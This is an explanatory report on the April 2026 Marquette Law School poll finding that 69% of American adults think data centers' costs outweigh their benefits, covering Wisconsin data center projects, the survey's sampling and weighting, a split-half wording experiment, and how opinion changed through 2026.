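# The April 2026 Marquette poll on data centers and the evidence on public opposition

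## Data centers, the Marquette poll and how to read a survey

In April 2026, Marquette University Law School asked a national sample of adults whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs or the reverse, and 69% said the costs outweigh the benefits. Majorities of Republicans (62%), Democrats (76%) and independents (73%) gave that answer (Marquette Law School, 2026).

To interpret answers to the cost-benefit question, readers need some background on data centers, who approves their construction, and what a survey of about a thousand people can establish.

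### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. Some companies run data centers for their own use, and others rent space in theirs to many customers. The disputes in Wisconsin mostly concern "hyperscale" centers, which are very large campuses that serve companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

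When someone asks a chatbot a question, a model running in a data center computes the answer. The chips that do this work use far more electricity than ordinary ones. In *Data Centers in 2026*, a talk given in northern Wisconsin in March 2026, Haensch (2026) compared them with household appliances. A typical central processor draws 125 to 190 watts, a little less than a rice cooker. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies buy to train and run AI models, draws 700 to 1,200 watts, between a refrigerator and a window air conditioner. A building with 100,000 of them needs 70 to 120 megawatts (million watts) for the chips alone. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it need more power.

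Meta's proposed contract with the utility Alliant Energy provides up to 220 megawatts for the data center it is building in Beaver Dam, a small Wisconsin city. *New details revealed for Meta's Beaver Dam data center* (WisPolitics, 2026) estimates that this could supply over 165,000 homes, based on an Alliant power plant whose 730 megawatts can supply more than 550,000. Beaver Dam has 7,831 housing units, and Madison, the state capital, has around 134,000. The comparison is rough, since 220 megawatts is a ceiling and a city also has shops, schools and factories, but neither point comes close to accounting for the difference of about twenty to one between the WisPolitics estimate and Beaver Dam's housing units.

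### Who decides

Local governments control land use through zoning and site plan review. In Mount Pleasant, a village south of Milwaukee, a plan commission reviews site plans and then the village board votes. In October 2026 the commission unanimously approved a revised Microsoft plan with more than a dozen conditions (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). A city can also pass a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new projects. Madison adopted one in January 2026 for data centers of more than 10,000 square feet.

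The electric utility must supply the power, and the Public Service Commission, Wisconsin's utility regulator, must approve what the utility charges. The commission also reviews contracts with individual customers, such as Alliant's with Meta. Alliant at first redacted much of that contract and disclosed more only after environmental and consumer groups complained. The contract runs for ten years and lets Alliant recover its costs if Meta cancels or uses less power than planned. Tom Content of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, told WisPolitics that a term of 15 or 20 years would protect other customers better.

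A utility can also propose a large-load tariff, which sets special prices and contract terms for customers that use very large amounts of power. We Energies, the state's largest utility, proposed splitting costs between data center operators and its other customers, but the commission rejected the plan. The Daily Reporter (2026) noted that by May 2026 the commissioners were considering a new version under which operators and developers would pay.

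A 2023 state law exempts data center developers from sales and use tax on servers, networking gear and other equipment. This equipment lasts three to five years, while the building lasts 15 to 25, so an owner replaces the equipment several times without paying sales tax. Haensch estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars over the life of one hyperscale center. Municipalities can also use tax incremental financing. They borrow money for building projects and repay it with the added property tax from a new development before any of that tax goes to the ordinary budget.

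### What people argue about

Haensch set many of the claims side by side, and utilities, residents and consumer groups have supplied others. People in favor of a project tend to argue that:

- Construction employs thousands of workers, and the finished center offers well-paid technical jobs.
- The spending spreads to other businesses, from makers of cooling equipment to restaurants and landlords.
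- A large new building widens the property-tax base and so holds down residents' own taxes.
- Big technology companies attract start-ups and form partnerships with local universities.
- Large new customers help to keep electricity affordable for everyone on the grid.

Opponents answer with costs of their own:

- Most of the jobs end when construction does.
- Households may have to pay for power plants and lines that only the data center needs.
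- Cooling can use a great deal of drinking water.
- Neighbors have to live with noise, dust, light and traffic, and with the loss of a rural landscape.
- Tax exemptions and financing deals can delay the public's share of the revenue by as much as 20 years.
- A town that relies on one very large taxpayer is in trouble if that taxpayer leaves.

### Wisconsin's projects

Developers came to southeastern Wisconsin in 2025 for its open land, its cooperative utilities and the sales-tax exemption, according to *Southeast Wisconsin vaulted to forefront of data center developments in 2025*, an overview by KABA, a Kenosha business group. The state already had some 40 data centers, most of them tiny. In January 2026 Wisconsin Public Radio counted seven big projects. Three were under construction, in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam, and four were proposed, in DeForest, Janesville, Kenosha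 and Menomonie. By the end of April, the DeForest and Menomonie proposals had stalled or failed amid local opposition, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026).

Microsoft owns the Mount Pleasant campus, on land once intended for a Foxconn electronics factory in a plan that failed. The first center, Fairwater, covers 315 acres in a village of some 28,000 people. Workers began to bring its equipment online in April 2026, the month of the national survey. By June it was fully operational with close to 550 full-time employees, as Lehr reported in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026). WisPolitics puts this first phase at about 450 megawatts, and Haensch puts the whole campus at 2,000. Microsoft expects to finish a second center next door in 2028, and in January 2026 the village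 board approved site plans for up to 15 more. The company has since reduced a nine-building plan to seven buildings while increasing the total floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet. It has faced a lawsuit over noise since July.

In Port Washington, on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Lighthouse for Oracle and OpenAI. The three companies announced it in October 2025. Vantage's page, *Port Washington (Lighthouse)*, lists 672 acres, four buildings and completion in 2028. *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* (Campos, 2026) gives the cost as $15 billion. A labor-management association said that between 2,500 and 2,800 union construction workers were on the site in September 2026, according to *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash* (Schulz,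 2026).

Published figures for Lighthouse's power needs range from 902 to 3,500 megawatts. The lower figure comes from Vantage and covers only the computers. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, lists 1,300 megawatts for a first phase and 3,500 for a full build-out on 1,900 acres, an area much larger than Vantage's campus. Some of the power may come from Point Beach, the state's only operating nuclear plant. In October 2026 We Energies announced a deal to let Oracle subscribe to 10% to 20% of the plant's output, which the Public Service Commission still had to approve (Kiefer, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*, 2026). That same month the developers were running advertisements across southeastern Wisconsin (Gaul, *Residents weigh benefits and concerns as Project Lighthouse data center ads hit*, 2026).

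Meta's center in Beaver Dam is the smallest of the three. WEDC's *Meta, state and local officials announce $1 billion data center investment* (2025), a release from the state's economic development agency, describes a campus of over 700,000 square feet that would open in 2027 and then support more than 100 jobs. Construction was still under way in September 2026. The utility's contract lists the project at 220 megawatts and is a better source than Haensch's slides, which list 400.

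### The Marquette Law School Poll

The law school announced its poll in November 2011 and released its first survey of Wisconsin voters in January 2012. Charles Franklin has directed it from the start. He had taught political science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison since 1992 and had co-founded the polling-analysis site pollster.com. He also worked on the ABC News election-night decision desk from 2002 to 2020. The poll's first national survey, in October 2019, asked about the US Supreme Court, and the poll began running national surveys every two months in July 2021. The Court remains a main subject, but the same respondents also answer questions on other national issues, now including data centers.

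Small donations to the law school's Annual Fund pay for the poll, according to Marquette University (2022), and the same fund paid for the April 2026 survey. So no technology company, utility or campaign group commissioned the data center question. *Marquette Law School Poll to release Wisconsin survey Tuesday March 24*, published by WisPolitics, notes that the Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling site, has ranked the poll second among more than 500 American pollsters. But such rankings depend heavily on how closely pollsters match election results, which can't be used to check answers about the costs and benefits of data centers.

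### Survey terms

Marquette's national surveys use a *probability panel*, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling. The research firm SSRS runs the panel. It draws most members at random from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses and recruits some by telephone. For each survey, it invites a selection of members to answer online. Random recruitment matters because people who volunteer for surveys may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has measured.

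Even a random sample comes out lopsided, because some people answer more readily than others. *Weighting* corrects for this by counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population on known traits. According to the methodology statement of the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 86% of respondents in the April survey were registered to vote, compared with 77% of American adults. SSRS therefore counted each unregistered respondent as roughly 1.6 people, on average, and each registered one as about 0.9. It also adjusted for age, sex, education, race, region, party, religion and several other traits. But if people who are wary of technology tend to avoid online panels, adjusting for age and education corrects only part of the resulting bias.

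The *margin of error* is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in drawing the sample. The usual standard is 95% confidence: if SSRS drew 100 samples in the same way, about 95 would land within the margin of the true figure. The formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( d × p × (1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of people interviewed, p is the share who gave an answer, and d is the "design effect", a penalty for the precision that weighting costs. Marquette interviewed 982 adults in April with a design effect of 1.2. At p = 0.5, where the margin is widest, this gives 3.4 percentage points, the figure Marquette publishes. At 69% it gives about 3.2.

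The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many interviews, and small groups have wide margins. In the May 2026 national survey, the margin was 5.3 points for 413 Republicans and 8.8 for 152 independents (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026). A comparison of two surveys includes the uncertainty of both, so with about a thousand people in each, a change of less than about five points may be due to chance alone. The margin covers only sampling error. Slanted questions or respondents who misremember can shift a result by more, and no formula gives the size of these other errors.

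Marquette asks about data centers as a *forced choice*, a question that offers two answers and no "don't know" or middle option. In April, 69% chose costs and 30% chose benefits, leaving about 1% with no answer. Elsewhere in the same survey, Marquette let people say they hadn't heard enough, and 29% did so when asked about Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. A forced choice shows which way people lean, including those who had hardly thought about the matter before, but it doesn't show how many people were in that group. This makes the 69% hard to compare with results from pollsters who offer an "unsure" option.

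*Leaners* are people who first call themselves independent and then say they are closer to one party. In the April sample, 36% first called themselves independent. Once Marquette counted leaners with their parties, the sample was 43% Republican, 41% Democratic and 15% independent. Counting them this way makes sense because leaners vote much like partisans. In Marquette's September survey, 90% of Democratic leaners and 83% of Republican leaners backed their party's candidate for Congress, as Franklin reported in *New Marquette Law School national survey finds Democrats expand lead* (2026). Among independents who lean to neither party, 40% wanted neither candidate. The "independents" in Marquette's results on data centers are only those who lean to neither party, about 150 people per survey.

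A percentage also depends on who is in the group. *Adults* means everyone aged 18 or over. *Registered voters* are on the electoral roll, and *likely voters*, in Marquette's usage, are registered voters who say they are certain to vote. In the April survey, Democrats led the race for Congress by four points among registered voters and by ten among likely voters. The 69% figure on data centers is for adults. SSRS explains that Marquette's regular Wisconsin surveys cover registered voters and people who plan to register, because the state allows registration on election day. A Wisconsin figure can therefore differ from a national one by a few points because different people were eligible to answer, even if opinion is the same.

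## The April 2026 national survey: method, questions and results

SSRS interviewed members of its panel online between April 8 and 16, 2026, and Marquette reported results for 982 adults. The cost-benefit question was one item in an interview that typically took about 18 minutes. Much of the rest concerned the war with Iran, the cost of living, President Trump, the coming congressional elections and the Supreme Court.

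### Who took part

SSRS emailed invitations to 1,853 panel members, according to the Marquette Law School Poll's methodology statement. A small first batch went out on April 8 so that SSRS could check the program, and the rest followed from April 9. Members who didn't respond got up to two reminders by email, and some also got a text message. Everyone who finished received an electronic gift card, and people without a high school diploma received a larger one because SSRS wanted more of them to take part.

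Of those 1,853 people, 1,010 completed the survey to SSRS's standards and 188 started but did not finish it. SSRS turned away 7 who were under 18 or would not give their age, and threw out the answers of 11 who finished in less than four and a half minutes. The remaining 637 presumably never began. SSRS also checked the open-ended questions for AI-written answers and found none.

About 55% of the invited members answered, but they had already agreed to join a panel. SSRS also publishes a cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who ignored or refused the original recruitment. For April it was 2.56%. Dividing that by 55% gives 4.7%, so out of every 1,000 people SSRS tried to recruit, about 47 joined the panel and about 26 would have completed this survey.

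A low response rate biases a result only if respondents differ from nonrespondents on the subject in question and weighting fails to correct the difference. The difference would have to be large to overturn the April majority. Respondents made up less than 3% of the people SSRS approached, so if only half of all adults really think the costs are greater, the figure among nonrespondents would have to be about 49.5%. That is nearly 20 points below respondents of the same age, education, party and so on, whereas Republicans and Democrats differed by only 14 points on this question. A bias of a few points is much more plausible, and nothing in the survey rules it out.

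The sample can be compared with one outside record, the 2024 election result. Before weighting, 37.2% of respondents said they had voted for Trump and 36.4% for Kamala Harris. Among those who said they voted, the shares were 49.8% and 48.7%, within half a point of the actual result. The match is partly due to SSRS balancing its invitations by party, and it does not show whether people who join online panels feel differently about technology.

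The survey ran only on the web and only in English, so adults who don't read English could not answer. SSRS's panel includes some people who answer by telephone because they don't use the internet or dislike online surveys, but they could not take part this time. SSRS compensates by giving more weight to online members who resemble the telephone members in background, attitudes and behavior. This works if the two groups think alike, but there is some reason to doubt that people who avoid the internet or online surveys share the online members' views on data centers.

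### How SSRS weighted the answers

SSRS weights each respondent in stages. It first corrects for people's unequal chances of being recruited to the panel, which arise because it samples some kinds of address more heavily than others and also recruits through prepaid cell phone numbers. It then adjusts for people who refused to join or later dropped out, and for the missing offline population. It also corrects for unequal chances of being invited to this survey, because it was more likely to invite the kinds of people its panel has too few of.

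The final stage is called *raking*. SSRS adjusts the weights until the sample has the right share of people at each level of education. Then it does the same for region, which slightly changes the education shares, and so on through a dozen traits. It repeats the whole list until the sample matches all the targets at once. The targets come mostly from government surveys, but those for party, religion and internet use come from a Pew Research Center survey from the first half of 2025. For party, SSRS uses what panel members said at about the time of Pew's survey, so the weighting doesn't erase any changes in party since then.

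Weighting usually has a modest effect on how much one person's answers count. On average, SSRS counted respondents whose education ended with a high school diploma as about 0.8 of a person each, and those who had not voted in 2024 as about 1.3. SSRS also limited the largest and smallest weights to keep a few unusual respondents from having too much influence. Marquette's account of the weighting also lists home ownership and the number of adults in the household as traits used.

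SSRS calculates the design effect from the weights w of all n respondents:

d = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

If every respondent had the same weight, d would equal 1. In April it was 1.22, so the 982 interviews provide about as much information as an unweighted simple random sample of 805.

### Three different totals

SSRS counted 1,010 completed interviews, but Marquette's release gives 982. The answers to each question add up to 964 in the toplines, Marquette Law School's (2026) tables of overall results.

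The counts in these tables are sums of weights. Their total normally equals the number of interviews, because pollsters scale the weights to average one. The April figures do not match, unlike those for July 2025 and May 2026. The weighted total for July 2025 in a companion file of trends from Marquette Law School (2026) is 1,005, the same as the number of interviews announced in SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll National Survey Finds Majority Support* (2025). In May 2026, SSRS's count of completed interviews and Marquette's sample size were both 1,001, according to the Marquette Law School Poll.

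The April methodology statement contains no explanation. Marquette may have dropped 28 respondents after SSRS set the weights. Removing them would have lowered the total weight by 46, or about 1.6 per respondent, from 1,010 to 964. This guess fits the numbers, but no document confirms it.

The discrepancy has little effect on the main result. Of the 964 respondents, 668 (69%) chose costs. That share would be 66% if the missing 46 had all chosen benefits and 71% if they had all chosen costs.

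The Center Square, a news service, described the 982 respondents as "voters", and other outlets reprinted the story. The respondents were adults, of whom 870 were registered to vote and 576 said they were certain to vote in November. Marquette's release has no separate data center result for registered voters, but we can calculate a minimum from the toplines. After weighting, 745 respondents were registered and 219 were not. Even if all 219 had chosen costs, 449 registered voters must have done so too, which is at least 60% of the registered voters in the sample.

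### The question

Marquette wrote two versions of the question, and SSRS showed each to a random half of the sample. One version began "Tech companies like Google and Meta (Facebook)", and the other began simply "Companies". Both continued that these companies "are investing billions of dollars around the country in construction of data centers" and gave the purpose as "to run artificial intelligence and other applications". Respondents then had to say which of two statements came closer to their opinion, "even if neither is exactly right". One statement was that the centers' benefits are greater than their costs, and the other was the reverse.

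The last clause of the instruction tells people with mixed feelings to choose anyway. Only 5 of the 964 respondents, by weighted count, skipped the question.

The short introduction contains two cues. The phrase "investing billions of dollars" suggests a benefit, and no matching phrase mentions power or water. The mention of artificial intelligence probably pushes answers the other way, since most respondents said elsewhere in the survey that AI is bad for society. Both cues appeared in both versions, so the April data can't show how much either one changed the answers or the direction of their combined effect.

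### Did naming Google and Meta matter?

Marquette compared the two versions in a split-half experiment, which gives different wordings of one question to random halves of a sample. Because the split is random, the halves should differ only by chance in age, party, views of AI and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording is responsible.

In the half that read about Google and Meta, 340 of 473 respondents (71.9%) chose costs, compared with 328 of 492 (66.7%) in the other half, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. These counts are weighted.

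To judge it, one needs the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two such halves:

SE = √( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the halves, and d the design effect. With the April figures:

SE = √( 1.22 × [ 0.719 × 0.281/473 + 0.667 × 0.333/492 ] ) ≈ 0.033

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6.4 points for the difference, which is larger than the observed gap of 5.2 points. If the company names had no effect, two halves of this size would still differ by at least 5.2 points about 11% of the time. A result is usually called statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%. Marquette Law School also concluded that the difference was not statistically significant, and it combined the two halves for all its other results.

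The experiment was too small to show whether naming the companies made a difference. The 95% range for the effect runs from about −1 to +12 points, which is consistent with no effect or a fairly large one. If naming the companies added five points, a test of this size would reach significance only about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, Marquette would need around 1,500 people in each half of the sample.

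Two other features make the comparison hard to interpret. First, the version with names mentions one company that respondents mostly liked, Google (56% favorable, 37% unfavorable), and one that they mostly disliked, Meta (28% favorable, 63% unfavorable), so any effect might come from Meta alone. Second, the toplines list the ratings of Google and Meta before the data center question. If the questionnaire followed the same order, all respondents had already been asked about both companies, including the half whose data center question didn't name them. That could have made the gap smaller.

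In the experiment, two-thirds of the people who read only about "companies" also chose costs, so hostility to Facebook did not produce the majority in the headline figure.

### Results by party and other groups

The share who chose costs rose from 62% in January to 69% in April, and by July 76% of registered voters in Wisconsin gave the same answer, as WisPolitics-State Affairs (2026) reported. Sampling error could not have made a minority view appear as a 69% majority in the April survey.

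The table gives the main groups. The margins of error use the weighted counts, a design effect of 1.22 and each group's own percentage. They are a little narrower than the margins pollsters usually publish because those assume an even split.

| Group | Weighted count | Costs greater | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 964 | 69% | ±3.2 |
| Republicans | 414 | 62% | ±5.2 |
| Democrats | 400 | 76% | ±4.6 |
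| Independents | 149 | 73% | ±7.9 |
| Question named Google and Meta | 473 | 72% | ±4.5 |
| Question named no company | 492 | 67% | ±4.6 |

The party counts in the table include leaners with their parties. Marquette doesn't state this in its release, but Trump's job approval, on which the parties differ far more, provides a test. Approval was 78% among Republicans, 20% among independents and 6% among Democrats. If leaners count with their parties, there are 414 Republicans, 149 independents and 400 Democrats, and the weighted average of the three figures is 39%, which matches the overall approval Marquette published. If leaners count as independents, there are 330 Republicans, 344 independents and 290 Democrats, and the average is 36%.

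The sample included so few independents that their 73% could easily be 66% or 80%, and the three-point gap between them and Democrats is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The evidence for a difference between the parties is firmer, because Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to choose costs and the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. A majority of Republicans also seems to have chosen costs, since the low end of their range is about 57%.

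The 14-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the costs and benefits of data centers is small for this survey. The parties differed by 35 points on a special tax on billionaires (91% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans in favor) and by 72 points on Trump's performance. The data center gap is closer to the one on a permanent moon base, which a narrow majority of Republicans supported and a narrow majority of Democrats opposed. On data centers, however, majorities of both parties took the same side.

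Ideology followed the same pattern as party. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to choose costs, but majorities of every ideological group did so. Marquette found that answers were "only slightly related" to income, education, age and region, but its release gave no percentages for these groups. Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported that majorities of men and women, and of all age and income groups, chose costs.

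A survey of this size can miss real differences between such groups. The sample had 167 people under 30 and 316 aged 60 or over, by weighted count. A gap between them would have to be about ten percentage points to stand out from chance. The same problem affects comparisons between regions, which are also very broad. SSRS uses the Census Bureau's four regions, so the Midwest combines residents of Port Washington with people hundreds of miles from any large project. Marquette did not ask how close respondents lived to a data center.

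### Views of AI

Marquette also asked whether the development of AI is good or bad for society, again as a forced choice, and 70% said bad. Among them, 83% said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Among the 30% who said AI is good for society, 62% said the benefits outweigh the costs. This is the only group in Marquette's release in which a majority gave that answer.

Together with the overall totals, these figures show how the two opinions combine. Out of every 100 adults, there were about:

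| | Costs of data centers greater | Benefits greater |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 58 | 12 |
| AI is good for society | 11 | 19 |

More than three-quarters of respondents were either negative about both AI and data centers or positive about both. Those who thought AI was bad were about 45 percentage points more likely to say that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits than those who thought AI was good. That gap is roughly three times as large as the gap between the parties.

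The survey can't establish that people oppose data centers because they dislike AI. That may well be true of many, and the question described data centers as running AI. But the survey measured both opinions once, in the same sitting, and several other explanations would produce the same results.

Opinions of data centers could also shape opinions of AI. Someone who has heard that a data center will raise electricity bills, or who has spent a year fighting one at village meetings, may come to think worse of AI. Distrust of large technology companies or pessimism about the country could also influence both opinions. In the same survey, 68% said the country was on the wrong track. Question order may also explain some of the link. The AI question follows the data center question in the toplines, and people who had just said that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits may have wanted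 their next answer to match.

Separating these explanations takes a different survey design. Marquette could ask the same panel members both questions again after some months and see which opinion tends to change first, or it could mention AI to a random half of the sample and not to the other. The April experiment varied the company names but mentioned AI in both versions.

The table also helps check the main result for one kind of bias, since an online panel might contain too many or too few critics of AI. If adults were in fact evenly divided on whether AI is good or bad, but each camp answered the data center question as it did in April, about 60% would choose costs. Correcting a 20-point error on AI would therefore lower the data center figure by only about 9 points.

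Many critics of AI use it themselves. In the same survey, 61% of adults said they had used an AI app in the past month, most often ChatGPT (39%), Gemini (23%) or the AI mode in a search engine (22%). Among those users, 60% called AI bad for society, compared with 85% of people who had not used any. Together, these figures mean that slightly more than half of the people who think AI is bad for society had used it within the month. A person can find a chatbot useful and still expect AI to do harm overall.

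The cause of the difference between users and non-users is also unclear. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people with a low opinion of it may avoid it. Education complicates the comparison further, because 75% of people with postgraduate degrees had used AI in the past month, compared with 49% of high school graduates.

### What Marquette did not ask

The two answers don't specify whose costs and benefits are at stake. The phrase "around the country" suggests those of the country as a whole, but a respondent might have thought of her own electricity bill or the town where a center is going up. The question therefore can't replace a local-siting question, which asks whether respondents favor or oppose a data center in their own area. Someone might think data centers are good for the country and still not want one across the road. An electrician who dislikes AI might think they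 are bad for the country but welcome two years' work building one nearby.

It is also unclear which costs people had in mind. They could have been thinking of power bills, water, noise, lost farmland, tax breaks or the effect of AI on jobs. Some may have taken "costs" to mean the billions that the companies were spending, since that was the only sum of money in the question. We can't tell from the 69% how many respondents had each concern, which matters because a utility commission can do something about bills but not about a fear that AI will put people out of work.

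The data center question did not measure how strongly people held their views, though Marquette measured this on several other subjects in the same survey. On the billionaire tax, for example, 46% were strongly in favor and 26% somewhat in favor. Marquette also did not ask how much people had heard about data centers, though it asked this about other items in the news. For example, 29% had heard nothing about two jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube.

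The poll also did not measure salience, meaning how much data centers matter to people compared with other issues. Marquette asked respondents to pick the issue that mattered most to them from a list of nine that did not include data centers. Inflation came first with 30%, and the war with Iran second with 24%. Some who chose inflation may have been thinking of electricity prices, but there is no way to tell how many.

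The survey had no question about what anyone should do about data centers. People who said the costs outweigh the benefits were judging the projects as they stand, or as they imagine them. They might want a national ban or a moratorium in their own county, or they might be content with a large-load tariff under which the operator pays for the power plants it needs.

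## How answers to Marquette's question changed from October 2025 to fall 2026

Marquette first asked the cost-benefit question of Wisconsin's registered voters in October 2025 and of a national sample in January 2026. The share saying the costs outweigh the benefits has since risen to 73% nationally by July and 78% in Wisconsin by August. Chance and changes in Marquette's wording could each explain some of the increase.

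### The national surveys

The overall figures in this table come from an August 5 release by Marquette Law School (2026). The columns on the right show the share of each party group that said the costs outweigh the benefits.

| Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Company names in the question | Costs greater | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21–28 | 1,003 | Probably none | 62% | 53% | 65% | 70% |
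| April 8–16 | 982 | Google and Meta, for half the sample | 69% | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| May 20–26 | 1,001 | None | 71% | – | – | – |
| July 22–29 | 1,076 | None | 73% | 66% | 72% | 80% |

The May toplines from Marquette Law School (2026) list only the overall result. Marquette interviewed another 1,023 adults in early September, and its September release reported that majorities still opposed data centers. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that answers to the Pew Research Center's surveys moved in the same direction over the year, although many respondents were unsure or knew little about the subject.

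The rise from January to April was seven points. Its standard error follows the same formula as the gap between two halves of one survey. With April's design effect of 1.22 applied to both surveys:

SE = √( 1.22 × [ 0.62 × 0.38/1,003 + 0.69 × 0.31/964 ] ) ≈ 0.024

The change is well outside the margin of error of 4.6 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error. If opinion had stayed the same, two surveys of this size would differ by seven points or more only about three times in a thousand.

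A change within one party has to be larger than a change in the full sample to stand out from sampling error. The July toplines from Marquette Law School (2026) include the party shares for every earlier survey. They imply that January's sample had about 420 Republicans, 415 Democrats and 160 independents, counting leaners with their parties. The next table uses these numbers.

| | Change, January to April | Margin of error | Change, January to July | Margin of error |
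|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +7 | ±4.6 | +11 | ±4.4 |
| Republicans | +9 | ±7.4 | +13 | ±7.1 |
| Democrats | +6 | ±6.7 | +10 | ±6.4 |
| Independents | +8 | ±11.3 | +7 | ±11.3 |

By April, the rise among Republicans was larger than chance would usually produce, while the rises among Democrats and independents could each have been chance. Republicans had not necessarily moved further than Democrats, because their rise was only three points bigger and the margin of error on that comparison is about ten points. By July, the rises among both Republicans and Democrats were larger than their margins of error. Independents probably moved too, but the sample of 160 is too small to show it.

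The mix of parties in the samples doesn't explain the increase. Republicans made up about 42% of January's sample and about 44% of July's, and the share of Democrats hardly differed. Republicans are the least likely to choose costs, so their larger share in July would have lowered the overall figure slightly.

After April the national series rose more slowly. The increase from April to July was 3.7 points before rounding, which is within the 4.3-point margin of error, so it may be due to chance. But three successive surveys each produced a higher figure than the one before, so a further small rise is more likely than not.

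### Which question did people answer in January?

All of these comparisons assume that January's respondents read much the same question as later ones. They probably did, because Marquette's August 5 release prints one wording, which begins "Companies are investing billions of dollars", beneath the results of all four surveys. But this is weak evidence, since the same table includes April's combined 69% without noting that half of those respondents had read a version about Google and Meta. The July toplines list earlier results for this exact wording and leave out January, but they also leave out May, when Marquette definitely used it, so the omission is weak evidence that January's wording was different.

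That list also gives the April result for the "Companies" wording as 72%, from 473 respondents, but in the April toplines those 473 people are the half who read about Google and Meta. The result there was 67% among the 492 who read only about "companies". One of the two documents appears to have swapped the halves. If the error is in the April toplines, the share choosing costs was lower, not higher, among respondents who read the company names. The experiment was too small to establish an effect in either direction, so the conclusion that the names did not create the majority still stands.

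The labels do affect how quickly opinion seems to have changed. Suppose that January's respondents read "Companies", and count only the April respondents who did the same:

- If the April toplines are right, the figures run 62%, 67%, 71% and 73%. The rise from January to April is then about five points, inside its margin of 5.7, and the rise from April to July is six points, just outside its margin of 5.5.
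- If the July toplines are right, the figures run 62%, 72%, 71% and 73%, and nearly all of the rise had happened by mid-April.

Both versions start and end with the same figures. The 11-point increase between January and July is about two and a half times its margin of error, and it doesn't depend on the April result. It is much less certain how far opinion had moved by the April survey.

### The Wisconsin surveys

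The Wisconsin question has the same two answers as the national one but a different introduction. In 2026 the introduction read, "There are several large data centers being proposed or under construction in Wisconsin." It did not mention AI or billions of dollars. The figures below come from Marquette Law School's August 26 release, *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026).

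| Interviews | Question mentions Microsoft | Costs greater | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | Yes | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| February 11–19, 2026 | No | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 11–18, 2026 | No | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
| July 8–16, 2026 | No | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
| August 12–20, 2026 | No | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |

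The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) pointed out that the March figure in Wisconsin matched the national figure in April. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people eligible to answer them differed. Still, the match makes it less likely that mentioning AI in the national question pushed people toward choosing costs, because the Wisconsin question did not mention AI and voters there chose costs just as often.

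The Wisconsin surveys also reach people in more ways than the April national survey, which took place entirely online. Marquette interviewed 891 Wisconsin voters in August, 94 of them by telephone. Of the 891, 664 came from the state's voter registration list and 227 from the SSRS panel. So the high figures in Wisconsin do not come only from members of online panels.

This mixture widens the margin of error. Marquette gives ±4 points for the full August sample, which implies a design effect of about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the national surveys. To save interview time, Marquette also put some questions, including both on data centers, to only half of the voters. Each half had about 445 people and a margin of ±5.7 points.

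With samples of this size, the change between any two consecutive surveys in 2026 is hard to interpret. The two-point difference from July to August, which Marquette described as opposition having "inched up", is far too small to separate from chance. The nine-point rise in the share from March to August is firmer. Marquette interviewed 850 voters in March, and even if only half of them answered the data center question, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points.

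Changes within the party groups from July to August call for even more caution. Independents made up 13% of the August sample, so only about 60 of them answered the question, and their nine-point rise since July is almost no evidence of a real change. The six-point rise among Democrats is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the three-point fall among Republicans is well within that range.

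### The break after October 2025

The largest jump in the Wisconsin series, from 55% to 70%, came when Marquette changed the question. The October 2025 version mentioned the projects in Wisconsin and then added, "though Microsoft recently announced it would not build one after facing community opposition". Marquette dropped this clause from February onward.

Marquette marks the difference in the notes to its tables, and WisBusiness' *Marquette poll shows further drop in voters’ data center views* (2026) mentions it when reporting the July result. But in the headline summary of its February release, Marquette Law School (2026) said that voters had "turned against data centers since October", which treats the whole jump as a change of opinion.

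Chance can't explain the change, because the margin of error on the difference is at most about eight points. We don't know how much the deleted clause mattered, or even in which direction. Reading that a community had opposed a data center might remind people of reasons to object. If so, the October figure was too high for a fair comparison, and opinion moved by more than 15 points. But the clause also described a large company backing down when residents objected, which might reassure people. In that case the October figure was too low, and part of the jump came from the change in wording.

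The party figures make it unlikely that wording alone explains the rise. Between October and February, the share choosing costs rose by 29 points among Democrats, by 21 among independents and by only 2 among Republicans. The clause could have produced this pattern only if it had reassured a great many Democrats and almost no Republicans. That is possible, but a real change among Democrats and independents is a simpler explanation.

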